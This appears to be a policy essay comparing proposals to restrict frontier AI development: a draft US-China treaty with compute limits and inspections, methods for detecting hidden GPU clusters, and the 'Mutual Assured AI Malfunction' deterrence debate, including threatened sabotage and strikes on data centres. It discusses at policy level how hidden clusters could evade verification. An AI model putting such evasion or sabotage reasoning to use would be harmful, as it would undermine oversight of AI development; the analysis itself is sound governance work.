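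The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

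An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, appoints the head of the technical body that coordinates inspections, and can amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties. To train a translation model with 10²³ operations, a French laboratory would need the signatures of both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

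The consensus rule weakens inspections of suspected secret sites, the part of the agreement that most needs to be strong. These "challenge inspections" require the approval of every Council member, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Their draft also lets each power rely on its own intelligence agencies, and a veto would look very like an admission of guilt, but it would clearly be better to let either power demand an inspection.

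### Rival drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in this draft with those in three others from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Ban on training runs above | Approval or monitoring of runs above | Ban on clusters above | Licensing or monitoring of clusters above |
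|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Not specified | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would both allow training runs a thousand times as large as Scher and colleagues would. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, that difference equals about six years of algorithmic progress.

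*A Narrow Path* is stricter than its ban on training suggests, because it also limits the size of clusters. Running at half speed, the largest cluster it allows would take more than six years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, so few developers would reach it. The largest cluster Aguirre would allow would perform as many in under eight months. Inspectors could also enforce a limit on cluster size just by counting chips.

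Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into hardware, records of where chips go and a regulator with legal powers. They draw on financial regulation as well as arms control.

### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do what their owners say, and also that nobody is running an undeclared one.

The simplest way to check declared sites is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Some other industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention that each American nuclear power plant has two, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. But inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking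 at them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out while keeping the owner's models and data confidential. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.) In outline:

1. Software in each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to show how the weights in any snapshot came about.
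3. An inspector retrieves some snapshots and asks the developer to account for them. The inspector can then rerun a small part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights.
4. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock without snapshots.

The rerun needs a computer that both sides trust, because inspectors could steal the model if they owned the machine, and the developer could fake the result if it did. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides help to guard.

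Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think each could expose a violation on its own if fully developed. A power meter shows how heavily the chips have been used, but not what they were used for. Inspectors would add up the work the owner had declared, rerun samples of it as a check, and ask the owner to explain any large gap between the total and what the power readings implied.

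This accounting must be extremely exact if the limit on training is low. At half speed, 100,000 H100s do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations is less than a tenth of 1% of that, so a power meter could not reveal it. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the owner would have to hide more than 60% of the year's work to exceed it.

Inspectors could also limit how many chips work together, without relying on controls inside the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with very slow connections to the outside. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange of training updates between groups is 800 gigabytes. This would take more than four minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second, and a training run may need many thousands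 of such exchanges. When the same model answers questions, it sends out only a few bytes for each word. The difference is large enough for the limit to work despite some cheating, but developers are finding ways to train with much less communication.

Few of these methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that most need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews could start soonest, but their usefulness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips running for months, rather than for clusters as small as 17 chips.

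### Finding hidden clusters

Undeclared sites are harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, start from Epoch AI's records. These link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million chips. Knowing who owns the chips may not be enough to find the building they are in. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of them.

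Satellites can find the large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four below. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary, while the time they would need to break a low limit is still short (again at half speed):

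| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Under 8 months | About 630 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | Under 6 hours | Under 8 months |

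The descriptions assume that the owner is not trying to hide. A government that had decided to cheat would try to hide its sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could break the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft in a weekend.

A higher limit would give satellites, spies and informers much longer to discover a violation, but would offer no protection if AI trained below it were already dangerous. Arms negotiators faced a similar choice with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for bringing chips under control in stages, starting with the largest clusters. I think it is a better precedent for setting the training limit itself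 no lower than inspectors can enforce.

Tracking new chips would make the search easier over time. If every chip leaving a factory went straight into a monitored building, inspectors would need to find the existing hidden chips only once, and those would gradually wear out. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for suspicious buildings, because many small sites may be able to share a training run. But the first search would take a while. Scher and colleagues do not expect the smallest covered clusters to be on the register until the second year, although their draft gives owners 120 days.

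Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate is rough, since the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers can. But they looked only at technical feasibility and did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They think legal, commercial or political obstacles might stop inspectors before technical ones do.

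### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues propose limits that members would also enforce against countries that did not sign. Members would refuse to sell such a country AI chips or the machines to make them. If it exceeded the limits anyway, they could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then escalate to "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres.

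The draft says Protective Actions should be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the rules, but a non-member would not have made that promise.

Under the draft, any member may take Protective Actions on its own if it has "credible evidence", and the Council reviews them only afterwards. An inspection requires the Council's prior consent, so it is procedurally easier to attack a suspect site than to inspect it.

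The threshold for an attack is also low. Under the draft's definitions, members must assume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A country that had never signed could therefore face attack for training a model half the size of DeepSeek's V3, which anyone could download in 2024. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and only a very broad reading would count a training run as an armed attack.

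Leaving the treaty would be almost as hard as refusing to join. A departing state would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment, and accept that members may still attack it if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. They cite sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but concede that precedents show only that such action is possible.

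Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the idea of enforcing limits from the air widely known. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and for governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by air strike, and should fear a war less than a breach of the halt. He accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt. Critics accused him of advocating violence, and he answered that he meant force by states under a public agreement, not attacks by individuals.

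Scher and colleagues keep the air strikes but put many steps before them and leave out the argument about nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war remains, however, because their rules do not distinguish between a refusing state with nuclear weapons and one without. Few governments would be willing to bomb Russia over a data centre.

Force is an even less plausible remedy between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a gentler sequence for doubtful cases: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, then require the suspect cluster to pause. If either power refused even that, the other would most likely resume training.

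### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Much of the draft follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has 191 parties and imposes unequal duties on them. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them, while all the others promise never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, the others get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons, and hardly any states have left the treaty.

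The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the agency also compares each facility's records with the material on site, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty but accepts inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose copying this arrangement to cover TSMC's factories.

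The AI draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But it distributes power less fairly. Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the IAEA's board of governors, but the board has 35 member states and the Council would start with two.

The draft AI treaty would have to achieve much more than the nuclear treaty has. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing the nuclear treaty, and North Korea signed, withdrew and tested a bomb. Most people still count that treaty a success because many more states might have built nuclear weapons. By Scher and colleagues' own standard, a single such failure with AI could be fatal. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold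 every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

### Surveillance, unequal power and lost benefits

The research ban would put thousands of people under observation because of what they know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how to enforce such bans, warns that governments could misuse the methods and that violators could use the research as a guide. Baker and colleagues worry about stolen secrets and concentrated power. They would limit checks to very large amounts of compute, reveal as little as possible to the inspectors and require several parties to approve any penalty.

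Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the powers in their draft treaty, but they consider the alternative worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but those who doubt it would see the draft as imposing surveillance as soon as the treaty took effect to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

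Supporters of the draft treaty defend its unequal division of power on the grounds that the United States and China already dominate AI and that a small council can act quickly. Other states would gain security and supervised access to chips, and some might later join the Council. This argument gives the United States and China a stronger reason to accept the draft than it gives countries such as India.

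On lost benefits, they say people could keep using existing AI systems, factories could go on making chips, and the technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They admit that the United States would give up its lead and that investors would suffer. The research ban would also stop some useful work, because a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model helps both hospitals and anyone trying to build superintelligence.

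The promise about existing systems has become harder to keep. Scher and colleagues left the running of models largely unrestricted because they thought the models of August 2025 could contribute little to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would have to use more intrusive means to control its use as well as its training. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so a treaty drafted today would probably need those controls from the start.

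### First steps

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once, and they sketch one way to work up to it. The two powers would begin with joint declarations, for example that neither will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between officials, confidentially disclose their most consequential systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two powers had tested ways to verify compliance.

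The United States and China took some early diplomatic steps in late 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the leaders settled on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

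None of this limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

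## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

The United States and China have agreed to talk about superintelligence but not to limit it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two might restrain each other without an agreement, because each can damage the other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a training-data company, when the paper appeared. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

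Suppose China learns that an American project is close to building superintelligence. If the project succeeds, the United States may gain weapons that overpower China's, perhaps even its nuclear forces. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it threatens China along with everyone else. China's leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which outcome is more likely. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

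Rival states would also have the means to disable an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. A state that expects its rivals to disable a project before it is finished has less reason to start one.

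A simple game shows how the threat is meant to work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the choice between two countries as supporters of a race see it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every mental task.) If both countries hold back, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other 0. If both race, each scores 2. Only the order of the scores matters. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

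Suppose sabotage cuts the lone racer's score from 4 to 2, making racing alone worse than holding back together. The country that held back must also end up with more than 2, or it would have done better to race as well. So sabotage has to protect the saboteur as well as hurt the racer, and it can protect the saboteur only if it stops the project or delays it for a long time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are describing how states will behave and do not advocate attacks. They do recommend ways to make the standoff more stable, however, so their paper is partly a prediction and partly advice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two, since MAIM could be likely without being desirable. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

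### From spying to open hostilities

The paper describes a sequence of steps that a worried state might take. The state would first spy to find out what its rival was building, then covertly sabotage the project to slow it. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who does not know how much force will be enough.

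Hendrycks and colleagues suggest four ways to keep this sequence under control:

- The rivals should make the steps clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a minor intrusion for the start of a war.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should let each other see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots.
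- They should not fortify their AI projects against sabotage.

The reason for the last suggestion is that a rival that can no longer slow a project with a cyberattack may feel it has to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. According to Delaney, this implies that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest standard of computer security, which is meant to keep out the most capable governments.

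Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and damage it. A company's security staff would find that balance hard to achieve. A foreign agency that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also copy it, and few companies would knowingly allow that risk.

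### Conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist from the study of deterrence to AI. Its conditions include that a state can see a rival's project, that both sides recognise the red line, and that the state can disable a project that crosses it. The rival must also believe that the state would do so despite the harm to itself.

Deterrence also needs assurance, which is easier to overlook. A state gains nothing from restraint if it expects to be sabotaged or dominated anyway.

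A small model shows how these conditions interact. A state attacks if:

p × L > C

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival's project will end in catastrophe for the state, L the size of that loss, and C the harm the state expects from attacking, including retaliation. If L is 100 and C is 20, the state attacks once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20%. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that an attack always works.

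**A false alarm.** The state starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that its rival is running a dangerous project. Its expected loss is 5, so it holds back. Then its intelligence service issues a warning. The service warns of 90% of dangerous projects, but it also warns of 10% of harmless ones. The chance that this warning is correct is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32%

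The expected loss is now 32, well above the 20 it would lose by attacking, so the state attacks, even though the odds are still two to one that the project was harmless. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of how this could happen in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service.

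Better intelligence can increase this danger, which is greatest when warnings are reliable enough to act on but still often wrong. If the service had warned of 20% of harmless projects, the chance that a warning was correct would have been only 19%, and the state would have ignored it. If the service had warned of 1%, the chance would have been about 83%, and mistaken attacks would have been rare.

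**A closing window.** So far the state has had to attack now or never. If it can wait and find out for certain, it avoids attacking a harmless project. The risk is that the chance to attack disappears first, because the rival finishes its AI or moves its chips into a bunker. Call the probability of that w. The expected loss from waiting is:

p × (w × L + (1 − w) × C)

With p at 32%, the choice depends on w:

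| Chance that the window closes first (w) | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of attacking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 20 | Wait |
| 25% | 13 | 20 | Wait |
| 50% | 19 | 20 | Wait, but only just |
| 75% | 26 | 20 | Attack |
| 100% | 32 | 20 | Attack |

The evidence against the rival is the same in every row. The state attacks in the last two only because it fears that it will not get another chance. This is the best argument for the advice against fortification, since a country that starts digging a bunker gives its rival a reason to attack before the bunker is finished. The same fear explains why inspections could help even if they never settled every doubt. If they gave an answer in a week instead of three months, the state would be less likely to lose its chance to attack while it waited.

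### Red lines that nobody can see

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people.

MIRI objects that this line is drawn about as late as possible. A company whose AIs do 90% of the research has not crossed it, and the change to 100% might not be visible from outside. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a process have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI.

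Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" still constrain people. Delaney adds that Russia is more cautious because it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down.

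These examples are less helpful than they look, because a country whose electricity is cut off by a cyberattack or whose border is crossed by a jet knows that something has happened and is unsure only about the response. With AI research, it may not know whether anything has happened. A vague threat can deter an act that everyone would notice, but an act that might go unnoticed is much harder to deter.

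Arnold's article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives more reasons to expect that intelligence agencies will miss a rival's progress. Agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leaves little to count. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, surprised them. A government that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread false reports that its AI is worse than it is. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival will treat all spying as theft.

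Transparency would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would be demanding inspections by threatening to attack any project that crosses a limit, but would need those inspections to know whether a project had crossed it. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and that would look very like blackmail.

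MAIM's success also depends on how fast AI advances. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Delaney thinks MAIM needs a pace somewhere in between, because China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if it is too slow.

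MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or when large numbers of them are gathered in one place. Foreign governments can observe both far more easily than they can observe research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could adopt earlier lines once they had better means of verification. These lines would resemble the draft treaty's limits and hold back harmless AI just as much, but states would impose them by threat instead of agreement.

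### Whether sabotage would stop a project

An attack that damages a project may not end it. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies as it proceeds, so after an attack they could go back to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. MIRI expects attacks on the hardware to be incomplete too, because the chips are of different kinds, in many places and under different owners. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but missed most of those it might have reached.

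In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection first made in 2025 with two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying all the very large sites in Epoch AI's count would leave about three quarters of the world's AI compute intact. It would delay the largest training runs, but the owners could rebuild.

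Suppose the attack in the model removes only half of the danger. The state then attacks only if half of p × L exceeds C, which raises the threshold for p from 20% to 40%. The warning that put p at 32% would no longer justify an attack. Imperfect weapons make mistaken attacks less likely, but they make the threat less likely to deter a state that really is building superintelligence.

Such a state might carry on even if it expected the sabotage to succeed. Suppose it values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 5 and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. A 10% chance of gaining 100 is worth 10, so the project still has an expected gain of 5 after costs. Iskander Rehman, writing with Mazarr and Karl Mueller for RAND, made the related point that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If it risks nothing worse than that loss, it may as well try.

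Rivals could strengthen the threat by making sabotage almost certain to work, which seems out of reach, or by threatening further harm on top of it. MIRI warns that threatening further harm replaces denial, in which the attacker only tries to make the project fail, with punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. But governments do not always choose the option with the highest expected value. A cautious leader might refuse to spend a fortune on a project with a nine in ten chance of failure, and MIRI concedes that this helps the case for MAIM.

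Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats to sabotage projects that use the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones. Money the rival spent on protecting its project would not go into research. If the rival fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, everyone would know its intentions. An attacker may also gain from uncertainty. Delaney notes that it could tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the target's armed forces unsure whether to trust their own AI.

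This is a reasonable defence of a more modest idea. Abecassis has seen something like it in war games, where the players for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and neither sabotage nor even bombing stopped them in any of the games that Abecassis had seen. A slower race is very different from a standoff in which nobody dares to try, though the delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate.

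### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because an attack does not pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

V* is the value the prize must have to justify acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the fixed cost of acting. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth 100,000 when the chance of disarming the enemy is 1%, but only about 122 when it is 90%. As long as both sides have submarines and missiles that would survive a first strike, π stays near zero and waiting is safe.

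The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI. If the winner would dominate the loser completely, the loser could not retaliate, so waiting is dangerous. Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because deterrence held in the Cold War when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. The RAND critique warned that such high stakes and so little certainty could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

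In Arnold's account, the balance could fail because each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence. Each therefore has a reason to attack first, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison a teaching device and think critics take it too literally. MAIM means disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They also say that the critics' complaints are mostly about the race to superintelligence, in which states would spy on each other and misjudge each other's progress even if no one had proposed MAIM. Clearer steps and better communication would make that less dangerous.

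Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race creates most of the danger, and their critics sometimes write as if nobody would think of sabotage unless a doctrine proposed it. But they also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody needs to know who was responsible. If a training run fails and the developer blames a software fault, it won't know it has been warned. If it suspects sabotage but doesn't know who did it, it can't tell whose objections to meet.

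A further difficulty is that the United States could threaten severe retaliation for any attack on its data centres. If China believed this, its loss from attacking might rise from 20 to 60 in the model, and it would hold back until it thought catastrophe more likely than not. The United States would then have removed the threat that was supposed to deter its own project. Nuclear-armed states already have a strong form of this protection. Rendall and colleagues doubt that nuclear powers would strike each other's data centres, though they think it could happen if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

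Experts disagree widely about the chance of such an attack. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a probability for each. There is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give:

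0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The result is sensitive to small disagreements. Giving every step an 80% chance yields 51%, while giving every step 50% yields about 13%. Even a 25% chance of success may not justify the strategy, because the other 75% includes outcomes as different as an American victory in the race and a nuclear war. Barnett and Scher, who prefer an international halt, rate the risk of war in a world of threatened sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate.

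### Promises not to dominate

A state could also protect its AI project by making rivals less afraid of it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states.

The United States would find it very difficult to reassure other countries if they were sure that it was about to gain overwhelming power. A promise made today would bind a government that might soon be too strong for anyone to punish. Public pledges are normally more credible because breaking them would damage a country's reputation, but a country that dominates the world can tolerate a bad reputation. A later president might also have different aims, and other governments may reasonably expect such power to change the people who hold it.

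In practice, rivals will be unsure, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can provide decisive power, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the Americans would then use it against China. The combined risk is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%, which is above the model's 20% threshold for an attack. If American promises cut the last figure to 50%, the combined risk falls to 18% and China would no longer attack, even though it would still think an American betrayal as likely as not.

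Patell and Guest look for promises that would be hard or impossible to break. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing its AI systems' behaviour, or require more officials to approve the systems' military use. Delaney suggests that the AI could also refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule, but doubts that Washington would accept such tight limits.

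American leaders have not sent reassuring signals. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission had already recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Reassurance about intentions also addresses only half of the original argument. A promise not to misuse AI would not reassure China if it fears that the Americans will lose control of the technology.

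### Riding out the change

Much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

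Mazarr expects many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, and years of testing and manufacturing before most of them brought real power. No single moment would then justify a preventive war, and so far neither government seems to expect such a moment. According to Mazarr, American officials assume their country is ahead and will stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further, citing MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence, especially among people who work in the technology.

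Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would keep up with the other's progress, watch it closely and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, would likewise make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

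This leads to the opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike, while Hendrycks and colleagues want it exposed. Fortification could make a standoff safer once it was finished, because rivals would have no reason to launch an attack that could not work. Construction would be the dangerous time, when a frightened rival could see that it would soon lose the chance to attack. A country that followed Mazarr's advice would therefore need to start while its rivals still thought superintelligence was a long way off.

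Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last indefinitely either. They want it to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. They think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage could provide a way to stop them until inspectors were ready to detect them. Threatened sabotage is easier to defend as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one, because inspections would reduce the false alarms and the fear that time to act is running out, which make it dangerous on its own.

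## What past sabotage and air strikes achieved

No state has yet attacked an AI project to stop it. The evidence on how long sabotage or bombing can delay a project comes from nuclear programmes and from a few strikes on data centres in 2026 that had other purposes.

| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Destroyed the reactor before it had run | Disputed; possibly none | Began a secret weapons programme |
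| Israeli air strike on Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, September 2007 | Destroyed the reactor near completion | At least 17 years | Cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt |
| Stuxnet worm at Iran's Natanz plant, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 8,700 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Replaced the machines and had about 19,000 by 2013 |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, from June 2025 | Badly damaged the three main sites | From a few months to two years, by early estimates | Kept its uranium and shut inspectors out of the damaged sites |

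The delays are uncertain because a delay is a comparison with what would have happened without the attack, and nobody can observe that.

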